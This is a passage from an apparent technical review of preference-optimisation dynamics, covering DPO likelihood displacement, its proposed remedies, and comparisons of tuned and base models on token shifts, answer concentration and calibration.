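"Canberra" and "Melbourne" each lose more than half their probability, although the step did not target them. "Sydney" gains 0.057, and only 0.008 of that comes from "Perth". Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected option always loses probability in this simplified model, and that the most likely of the other options always gains. Whether the rest gain or lose depends on the starting distribution. If all options start equally likely, all except the rejected one gain equally, but if one option dominates, the others tend to lose.

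The loss is much smaller when the rejected answer is likely. Suppose "Perth" starts at 0.50, "Sydney" at 0.45, "Canberra" at 0.03 and "Melbourne" at 0.02. The same step lowers "Perth" to 0.286 and raises "Sydney" to 0.666, while "Canberra" and "Melbourne" lose only 3% and 4% of their probability. They lose less because "Perth" now has plenty of probability to lose and the logit of "Sydney" rises by a smaller amount.

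The push against a token also gets stronger as the token becomes less likely. Here it lowers the logit of "Perth" by 0.50 when the token's probability is 0.50, and by 0.99 when the probability is 0.01. In instruction tuning, by contrast, the push towards a demonstrated token weakens as the model learns it. DPO reduces its gradient as the gap between the two answers widens, but this reduction depends on the whole answers, not on how unlikely each rejected token already is.

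This matters most for off-policy data, because responses written by a person or another model often contain tokens to which the model being trained assigns low probability. Ren and Sutherland also found that responses lost probability faster during DPO when the model had been instruction-tuned for more epochs beforehand. They attribute this to the model starting DPO with more sharply peaked predictions and a lower probability for the rejected responses.

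### Most responses fall together

To test the account on language models, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on the datasets and model families they had used for instruction tuning, and again tracked responses that were not in the training pairs. The preferred response's score typically rose briefly, then fell more slowly than the rejected response's. Rephrasings of both responses also lost probability, and those of the rejected response lost it faster. The gap between the two training responses kept widening, so someone watching only the loss would have thought training was going well.

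The probability had gone to the tokens that were already most likely. Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the model's top-ranked next token at each position in the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, which was more than the log-probability of the demonstrated responses rose in their instruction-tuning run.

What Ren and Sutherland call the greedy response is the total log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the preferred response. It measures how sharply the model's predictions peak along that response. It isn't the log-likelihood of a text the model would write, because each prediction follows the preferred response's earlier words rather than the model's own earlier choices. Ren and Sutherland suggest that sharper predictions could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training, since a top-ranked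 token need not belong to a good answer.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in a much simpler setting. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the preferred and rejected answers were single tokens. They instruction-tuned each model for one epoch, then trained it with DPO on one prompt for 100 steps, repeating this with up to ten prompts. The table gives some of the results, averaged over runs in which the loss fell throughout.

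| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Forms of "Yes", and "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "No", and also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Forms of "Sure", and also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

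Displacement is called benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Llama's move from "Yes" to "yes" is benign, and an evaluator who adds up the probabilities of each answer's spellings might see no fall. OLMo's move from "No" to "Yes" is catastrophic because it reverses the meaning.

The falls in the table, however, are the largest between any two training steps, and the paper's appendix shows that the worst shifts were often temporary. OLMo's probability for "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40 after five steps, but by step 100 the largest gains were for "no" and "No" with leading spaces, at 0.40 and 0.44. In Gemma's "No over Never" runs and Llama's "Sure over Yes" runs, the preferred token's probability ended more than 0.8 above where it started. But real preference training usually goes over each pair only a few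 times, so an early shift could still matter.

Razin and colleagues explain why "Yes" can gain at all by looking at how the model computes its logits. The network produces a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, and the final matrix holds another such list for each token, called its unembedding. A token's logit is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Training on a single-token pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points that way.

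Suppose each unembedding has two numbers, the first of which runs from negative to affirmative. "No" minus "Never" is then (1, 0), which points towards "Yes":

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 1) | −2 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| No (preferred) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

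"No" overtakes "Never", as intended, but loses a quarter of its probability, and "Yes" overtakes both. The logit of "No" falls because its dot product with "Never" (3) is larger than its dot product with itself (2). The numbers are invented and leave out changes to the unembeddings, which would favour "No". But the example shows how a model trained on a pair of similar answers can learn what separates them instead of what they share.

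### A similarity score that predicts displacement

For answers of several tokens, the hidden embeddings at each position matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a score from them, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = (preferred sum · rejected sum) − (preferred sum · preferred sum)

Each sum is over the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the answer's tokens. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts that the preferred answer's probability will then fall further.

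To test this, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES and trained a separate model on each of five sets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The preferred responses' log-likelihood rose when models were trained on the low-scoring sets and fell with the high-scoring ones, with larger falls at higher scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of the two answers' final hidden embeddings.

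CHES also increases with the length of the rejected response, because almost all the dot products between hidden embeddings are positive and a longer response adds more of them. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. The experiment therefore shows that CHES can identify harmful pairs, but not how much of its success comes from similarity alone. Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version to filter data.

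### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

The most serious case in their paper involves safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

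DPO on these pairs lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The models were trained only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

Both models already refused most of the prompts, and in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much as in "No over Never", and some of that probability moved to compliance. Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained separately on pairs of two non-refusals. These results are stronger evidence of harm than those from the single-token runs because they are based on the responses the models generated.

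These findings don't show how common the problem is. Razin and colleagues note that developers have used direct preference methods successfully for general instruction following, so displacement may often be harmless there. A drop in one long response's log-likelihood from −150 to −170 nats may also make no practical difference, because users would almost never have seen that exact text anyway and the model may still give the same answer in other words.

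### How the two explanations fit together

The squeezing effect cannot by itself explain the single-token results. Ren and Sutherland's calculation covers only the push against the rejected answer. When both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the push towards the preferred answer cancels the changes to all other logits. The preferred token's logit rises by the step size, and the rejected token's falls by the same amount. If the hidden embedding is fixed, as Ren and Sutherland assume, the preferred token must then gain probability. The preferred answer "No" can lose probability only because training also changes that embedding.

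The cancellation is incomplete for longer answers because, once the texts diverge, the model predicts the later rejected tokens in contexts that never occur in the preferred answer. Lowering the probability of those tokens can then squeeze probability towards the most likely ones. The two explanations also differ on where the probability goes, since squeezing raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, whereas the embedding account favours tokens that lie in the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

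An equation from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, helps to connect them. Consider one small step on one pair. Let g be the gradient of an answer's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, and let the weights be the strengths with which the loss pushes each answer:

change in preferred ∝ (preferred weight × |g preferred|²) − (rejected weight × g preferred · g rejected)

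change in rejected ∝ (preferred weight × g preferred · g rejected) − (rejected weight × |g rejected|²)

DPO gives both answers' gradients the same weight. Suppose the preferred answer's gradient has length 10, the rejected answer's has length 15, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Their dot product is 120, so with weights of 1 the preferred answer's log-probability changes by 100 − 120 = −20 and the rejected answer's by 120 − 225 = −105, in arbitrary units. The gap between them grows by 85, but both answers become less likely.

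With equal weights, the preferred answer's probability falls when the cosine similarity times the length of the rejected gradient is greater than the length of the preferred gradient. Similarity matters, as Razin and colleagues argue, and CHES has the same form as this condition, but the rejected gradient must also be larger than the preferred one. Long answers tend to produce large gradients, and so do unlikely tokens, which fits Ren and Sutherland's warning about unlikely rejected responses. In the example, reducing either the cosine to 0.5 or the rejected gradient's length to 12 would make the preferred answer's probability rise.

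The equation describes a single pair, but in a real dataset the updates for other pairs also affect the preferred response's probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that gradients from one pair change the probabilities of related responses in other pairs, and suggests this as another possible cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues prove that adding pairs can lower a preferred response's probability even when the preferences in those pairs are quite different.

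### Choosing different data

If pairs of similar answers cause displacement, developers can remove them. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the harm returned when they kept more. Their training set held about 370 pairs, so the 5% sample contained only about 18. Less training could explain why the harm disappeared, though not why refusals increased. Razin and colleagues didn't test whether this much filtering helps with general instruction following, where the discarded pairs might contain useful information.

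*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them in a curriculum. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B, MixDPO outperformed two losses with extra terms meant to prevent displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but uses them as comparison signals about the goal of training rather than as direct examples for a fixed loss.

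Ren and Sutherland propose instruction tuning the model on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected response more likely, so when DPO then lowers its probability, the other responses lose less of theirs. They tried this with Qwen1.5-1.8B on 5,000 examples from Anthropic's dataset, and used two other models to compare its responses with those from the usual procedure.

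| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model is slightly worse before DPO, as expected after training on rejected responses, but better afterwards. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. After two epochs, the model scores 15 points above an even split with one judge and less than 2 points above with the other. The experiment used one small model, so it is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the recipe's value in current systems.

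On-policy data should help for the same reason, because a response sampled from the model is usually not very unlikely, but it can also make the two responses in a pair more similar. Sampling twice from a model that usually refuses produces two similar refusals, and displacement was severe when Razin and colleagues trained on such pairs. When they instead trained on refusals and non-refusals written by a range of other models, the preferred responses gained probability. This run used a lower learning rate, so the data may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that clear contrast between the responses can matter more than whether they came from the model being trained.

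### Changing the weights in the loss

A common remedy adds an instruction-tuning term to the DPO loss:

combined loss = DPO loss − lambda × log P(preferred answer)

The extra term rewards the preferred answer's own log-likelihood, so lowering the probability of both answers is now penalised. In the refusal experiment it prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering raised them further. Guo and colleagues object that such a term may work against the original purpose of preference training, because it trains the model to imitate the preferred answer even though the label means only that this answer was better than one alternative.

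A strong extra term can also raise the rejected answer's probability. Contrastive preference optimisation, which shares the abbreviation CPO with the constrained method described earlier, includes such a term. Chen, Wu and colleagues found in their experiments that it often raised the probability of both answers.

Another approach is to multiply the rejected answer's part of the DPO loss by a factor below one. This raises the preferred answer's probability but leaves a smaller gap between the two answers. In the gradient example above, with a rejected weight of 0.8, the preferred answer rises by 4 instead of falling by 20, but the gap grows by 64 instead of 85. A weight of 0.5 is too low, because both answers then rise.

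*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces CW-DPO, which sets this factor separately for each rejected answer in models that process images and text. The factor shrinks towards zero when the rejected answer's average log-probability per token is already low. Qwen2.5-VL-72B trained with CW-DPO scored 74.6% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, compared with 71.1% with ordinary DPO and 71.8% with instruction tuning alone. CW-DPO also changes the instruction-tuning stage, but in the paper's ablations most of the gain came from the new weighting. The changed stage is hard to interpret because the text describes it as keeping rejected answers from becoming too unlikely, but the printed penalty applies when they are too likely.

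Chen, Wu and colleagues calculate the range of weights that would lower the rejected answer's probability without lowering the preferred answer's, which they call the disentanglement band. In the example, the preferred answer's weight must be between 1.2 and 1.875 times the rejected answer's, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. Their method, reward calibration, moves the ratio towards the length of the rejected gradient divided by the length of the preferred one. Here that is 1.5, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. The method rescales the gradients without changing the value of the loss. The band narrows as the two gradients become more similar, so near-identical answers remain difficult to separate.

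The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. DDRO is a loss that weights the two answers separately.

| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral 7B, DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DDRO | 45.25 | 45.20 |

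The two large gains come from training runs that had failed. Without calibration, both scored 22.7% on ARC, slightly below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Where training had gone normally, calibration made little difference. The method therefore looks useful for protecting against unstable training, but there is little evidence that it improves a run that is already stable. It adds only about 0.4 hours to an 11-hour run with Mistral.

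### Changing what the loss penalises

Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that is smallest when the tuned and reference probabilities are equal. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, each answer's beta is the usual beta divided by the ratio of the answer's tuned probability to its reference probability. If an answer's tuned probability halves, its beta doubles, which should resist a further fall.

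They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those of the reference model:

| Epochs | Win rate after DPO | Win rate after SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

DPO was slightly ahead after one epoch, within the margin of error, and then deteriorated quickly. SquaredPO stayed close to the reference model throughout, so the experiment shows that it resists damage from long training more than that it improves summaries. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% continued to fall in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, but not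 that it is sufficient.

Guo and colleagues show that the full DPO loss can be split into a part that uses the preference labels and a regulariser that doesn't need them. The usual version computes the regulariser only on the answers in the dataset, so it doesn't control their total probability. Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, treats all other answers as a single answer, whose probability is one minus the total for the answers in the dataset. This sets how much probability the other answers should hold in total, and PRO performed as well as DPO or better in their experiments. But PRO cannot distinguish between those other answers. In the example with "No" and "Never", it would limit how much probability could move from that pair to other answers, without specifying whether it should go to "Yes" or to a more polite refusal.

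*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. Its regulariser kept the likelihood of preferred responses roughly steady under DPO. With SimPO, it made rejected responses much less likely without lowering the likelihood of preferred ones. If a few tokens cause much of the fall, a large drop in a response's total log-likelihood need not mean that most of its tokens have become much less likely.

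*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* links squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply. Errors grow quickly along these directions when training lowers an answer's probability. The paper applies an existing technique that computes each gradient at slightly altered parameters, but alters only the output layer to limit the extra computation. The method improved DPO on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

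### What a two-answer test misses

Displacement and a failure to reorder answers can each occur without the other. Razin and colleagues note that the preferred answer often remains more probable than the rejected one while both lose probability. Ranking accuracy can then stay high, or even improve, as the model becomes less likely to give either answer.

In the example with "Yes", the model goes from failing to passing a test that compares only "No" and "Never", because the log-odds of "No" over "Never" rise from −0.22 to +0.78. In the same step, the total probability of those two answers falls from 0.90 to 0.44, and "Yes", which the test leaves out, moves from last place to first.

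The answer that benefits may also be one the model already ranked first. After the step against "Perth", the log-odds of "Canberra" over "Perth" rise from 1.79 to 2.84 nats, so a test of that pair shows an improvement. But "Canberra" also falls further behind "Sydney", with the gap growing from 2.71 to 3.55 nats, and a user is now more likely to get the wrong capital. An evaluator can catch both cases by adding the model's most likely response and an answer of opposite meaning to the candidate list, and by reporting the candidates' total probability along with their order.

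## How different released tuned models are from their base models

Much of the evidence so far comes from training runs designed to study a single loss. Released models go through several stages of training, and studies comparing them with their base models seem to disagree. Some follow a tuned model's response token by token and find that the base model usually favours the same token. Others compute the probabilities of a fixed list of answers and find that tuning changes them drastically.

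### Where the base model ranks the tuned model's words

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, made the best-known case that tuning changes base models little. They used tuned models to answer 1,000 prompts, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the tuned model's answer so far, then checked where the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

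For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and the chat model's chosen token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct, which had instruction tuning only, also had few shifted positions. The tokens that shifted most often related to style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". In a response that gave "Chihuahua" as its answer, the breed's name, weight and length were all at unshifted positions.

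The differences were largest at the start of a response. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell as the response went on, and soon after the fifth token the chosen token's average rank in the base model was below five. Part of this decline follows from the method, because the base model continues a response that has already begun. Untuned models often repeat a question instead of answering it, but an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" already settles which of the two the text will do.

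Lin and colleagues also showed that a prompt can give base models much of the style they lack. The prompt contained a general instruction and three example answers written in the style of a chat assistant. With it, strong base models matched or outperformed Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat in their evaluation.

At the rates for Llama 2, a 200-token response from the tuned model still contains about 45 tokens that the base model does not rank first, including about 16 outside its top three.

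### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took their results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues had proposed it earlier in 2023, after turning a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 example responses. They argued that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pretraining, and that alignment (instruction tuning and preference optimisation) only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. The hypothesis fits the pattern already described for instruction tuning, in which whole styles of answer move up or down together.

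The original wording of the superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't specify what would count as evidence against it. Critics, including Lambert, objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving well after the first thousand examples. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) respond by restating the hypothesis in terms of program length. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score. If the program can use a pretrained model, the model's weights don't count towards the program's length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. A program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of weight changes, so researchers can compare all three kinds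 of adaptation in bits.

The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One of the programs, only 4,358 bits long (about 545 bytes), brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, but SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, kept improving until its program reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

After post-training, making programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, and SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making existing abilities easier to reach. However, the developers included training data for GSM8K in post-training, which could explain part of the effect.

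This definition also changes what "superficial" means, because a short program can change a ranking a great deal. The instruction "Answer every question in French" takes about 30 bytes, but it would reverse the order of most pairs of English and French answers. The debate about reasoning also remains open. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier token-level comparisons suggested.

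*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examines whether tuning changes the information inside a model or only how the model uses it to answer. Six base models and their tuned versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock also trained simple classifiers (probes) on the models' internal activations. The probes separated the two kinds of text well. The models' answers separated them poorly, and the models often assigned higher log-odds of "AI" to human texts than to generated ones.

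Laubrock found that tuning made these judgements worse on average, lowering sensitivity by 0.34. Sensitivity is roughly the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. A general bias towards answering "human" cannot explain the wrong order, because it would lower the log-odds of "AI" equally for every text.

Tuning had the opposite effect on another task, in which the models judged whether statements were true, including statements with a negation. Probes could read the right answer almost perfectly from every model, but several base models answered poorly, and tuning corrected them. Laubrock concludes that the results for how models represent the text largely fit the hypothesis. But the results also show that changing how a model uses its representations can make its judgements much better or much worse.

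Laubrock's study also measured how the log-odds responded to a stated base rate. If the stated share of AI-generated texts rises from 50% to 80%, the log-odds of "AI" should rise by log 4, or 1.39 nats, for every text. The log-odds shifted by less than the stated change implied in base models and by more in most tuned models, so tuning changed how strongly the models responded to the same evidence.

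### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to two ways of training models on reasoning problems, supervised fine-tuning on written solutions and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

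| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, from Lin and colleagues | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, from Zhang and colleagues | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO, from Zhang and colleagues | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The first row covers the full change from a base model to a chat model. The other two cover only one further round of training, because the starting models were already tuned: two Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched off, and a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The two rounds differed in length and learning rate as well as method. Supervised training ran for about 1,500 steps and GRPO for 190, and the learning rate for supervised training was five times as high.

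GRPO shifted Qwen3-8B less than supervised training did but improved its general reasoning more. The model's average score rose from 60.2 to 63.8 with GRPO and to 61.7 with supervised training. The tokens that shifted after supervised training included many words from task descriptions, such as "requested" and "allowed", while those that shifted after GRPO were more often words used in calculation, such as "count" and "sum". Zhang and colleagues conclude that supervised training taught the model much of the data's surface style along with the task.

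Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, made a similar comparison starting from a true base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base model's next-token predictions and those of each trained model, using the trained model's own solutions to competition mathematics problems as the text. The divergence runs from 0 for identical predictions to 0.69 for predictions with no token in common.

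The divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions after DAPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and at more than 98% after SimpleRL, another form that restricts updates more tightly. Supervised training on 42,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning changed considerably more positions, throughout the response. The changes from reinforcement learning were largest near the beginning and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

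Reinforcement learning also introduced few new candidates. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's first choice was the same as the base model's about 30% of the time. It was in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Supervised training promoted more tokens from lower in the base model's ranking.

For their main measurements, Meng and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens that together held 70% of the probability, because the models sampled from this set. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.71 and the other gives it 0.99, both probabilities are treated as 1 and the measured divergence is zero. The changes were still sparse when they repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions, so the cut-off doesn't explain the main result. But it hides changes among less likely tokens, which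 matter when an evaluator compares answers that the model would rarely write.

The few positions that changed had a large effect on accuracy. The base model solved about 8% of the AIME 2024 problems and the SimpleRL version about 25%. When Meng and colleagues let the base model write but replaced some of its tokens with the SimpleRL version's where the two diverged, an average of 38 replacements per response was enough to reach 25%. In the opposite experiment, 29 tokens from the base model lowered the SimpleRL version's accuracy to about 8%. Many of the substituted tokens looked like reasonable alternatives, but they changed how the solution continued.

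### Why on-policy training may move less

In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own responses, so an unlikely token gets little reinforcement because the model seldom samples it. The gradients for a single token show by how much. In supervised training on a demonstrated token k, the push on each token's logit is the target minus the predicted probability. Now suppose that the model samples the token itself and receives a reward of 1 for k and 0 for anything else. The average push is then

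average push on logit i = P(token k) × (target i − P(token i))

On average, reinforcement learning's push towards the right token equals the supervised push multiplied by the probability of sampling that token. The push is half as strong if that probability is 0.5, and a thousandth as strong if it is 0.001. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens choices that the model already makes fairly often, which fits Meng and colleagues' finding that most new first choices came from the base model's top three.

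GRPO reduces this difference by dividing the rewards by their spread within each group of responses, so a rare success counts for more. But if every response in a group gets the same score, comparing them provides no training signal. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose problems that the starting model solved in some but not all of its eight attempts.

Supervised training raises the probability of every token in the demonstration, with the largest updates for tokens the model gives low probability. When another model or a person wrote the demonstration, many of these unlikely tokens reflect the writer's habits and don't affect whether the answer is right.

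A KL penalty can also keep a model close to its starting point, but DAPO left most positions almost unchanged without one. The number and size of the updates also matter. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of examples and training steps, Meng and colleagues found that supervised training changed the weights of Qwen2.5-32B about 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did, and those of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model about 6.9 times as much.

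Some of the difference may come from the text used to compare the models. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning writes in that style, which the base model predicts less well than text closer to its own. Training the model with the supervised loss on its own correct responses, with the same number and size of updates, would test more cleanly whether on-policy sampling is the cause.

### Random numbers and concentration

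The strongest evidence for large changes comes from questions with no right answer, such as Ansari's request for a random integer from 1 to N. An unbiased model should give each integer the same probability. In all 15 usable pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model's probabilities were further from uniform than the base model's.

The table shows six of the pairs for integers from 1 to 30. The distance is the total variation distance from a uniform distribution, which can be at most 0.967 here.

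| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Most probable integer, base | Most probable integer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

Gemma's base model assigned the answer 17 a probability of about 0.03, slightly less than an equal share. The tuned model assigned it 0.9996, an increase of about 3.5 nats in log probability. This is called concentration: probability gathers on fewer answers, whether or not their ranking changes.

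The most probable integer changed in 12 of the 15 pairs, but this is a weaker result than the concentration because several base models had hardly any preference among the integers. For instance, the base OLMo model gave its most probable integer a probability of 0.045, compared with 0.033 for an equal share, so a small shift could have put another integer first.

Tuning also changed which kinds of numbers the models avoided. Among integers from 1 to 100, the typical base model gave multiples of 10 (excluding 100) 0.92 times their probability under a uniform distribution, while the typical tuned model gave them almost no probability. For other multiples of 5, the ratio fell from 1.10 to 0.16. Base models already gave the endpoints of a range, 1 and N, only about 0.3 to 0.6 times the probability of an average integer between them, and tuned models almost never chose either.

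The tuned models didn't converge on one top number. For ranges beyond 1 to 10, no integer came first in more than 42% of their tests. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B ranked 17 first, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993. Tuning can therefore concentrate each model's answers without making different models give the same answer. In Parikh's one-word census, by contrast, many models had the same top word.

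The tuned models' opening phrases and the sampling settings, two of the usual explanations, don't account for the effect. Ansari fixed the point where the answer begins in both models, and discarding the least likely 5% of tokens changed the distributions by a median of only 0.035. But the base models were given two solved examples and the tuned models a chat prompt, which could have contributed. The models also had no more than about 8 billion parameters. Questions with a known answer leave less room for such an effect, since a good base model already puts most of its probability on the right answer.

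### Confidence before and after tuning

How concentrated the probabilities are also matters for factual questions, because a model can keep its answers in the same order but start giving the first one too high a probability. A model is well calibrated if the answers it assigns a probability of 0.70 are right about 70% of the time.

The training objectives suggest why calibration could suffer. Suppose a model cannot tell a set of questions apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the rest. The average next-token loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.70, which is the calibrated value. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for each right answer, its average reward is highest when it always chooses A.

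A KL penalty limits this but doesn't remove it. The average reward is 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, so with a beta of 0.1 the optimal log-odds of A over B rise by 0.40 ÷ 0.1, or 4 nats. If the reference model was calibrated, the probability of A goes from 0.70 to 0.99. The ranking and accuracy don't change, but the model becomes far too confident.

In most measurements, tuned models are less well calibrated than their base models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points. Using the chat template raised calibration error by another 2.7 points, so if the model and the prompt format change together, the measured effect of tuning will include some of the template's effect.

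Instruction tuning can make a model overconfident even without preference optimisation. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that it did so in open models tested on MMLU, whichever tuning dataset the developers had used. The paper suggests that the cause is how models generalise to questions unlike their tuning data, which would explain why a loss that rewards calibrated predictions on the training data can still produce overconfidence on other data. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the demonstrated token to the others, reduced the calibration error with little effect on accuracy.

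Tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of base and tuned models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Five tuned models were less well calibrated than their base models and three were better. For Qwen2.5-3B, tuning reduced the calibration error from 0.220 to 0.085. The study calculated confidence from the log-probabilities of freely generated text on 500 examples, so both the task and the method could explain why the results differ from those on exam questions.

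*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines the related question of whether a model's uncertainty over its own generated text matches its loss on real text. Instruction tuning reduced the mismatch in all the model families tested except Llama 3, where the mismatch appeared to increase. The paper suggests that a problem with the tokeniser settings may explain the Llama 3 result. A model can be well calibrated in this sense and still be overconfident about which answer is right.

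The evidence on preference optimisation alone is weaker. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) selects four models trained with DPO or RLHF because they are notably poorly calibrated. Its selection confirms that poor calibration occurs after preference optimisation, but does not show how common it is or which training stage caused it. Measuring the same model's calibration before and after DPO or RLHF, with the same questions and prompt format, would separate the effect of that stage from that of instruction tuning.

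### How the same first choice can hide a large change

Lin and colleagues' method records the base model's rank for one token at each position. It doesn't record how probable that token is in either model or what happened to the alternatives. Suppose that the next-token probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Base probability | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.980 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.001 |
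| C | 0.25 | 0.019 |

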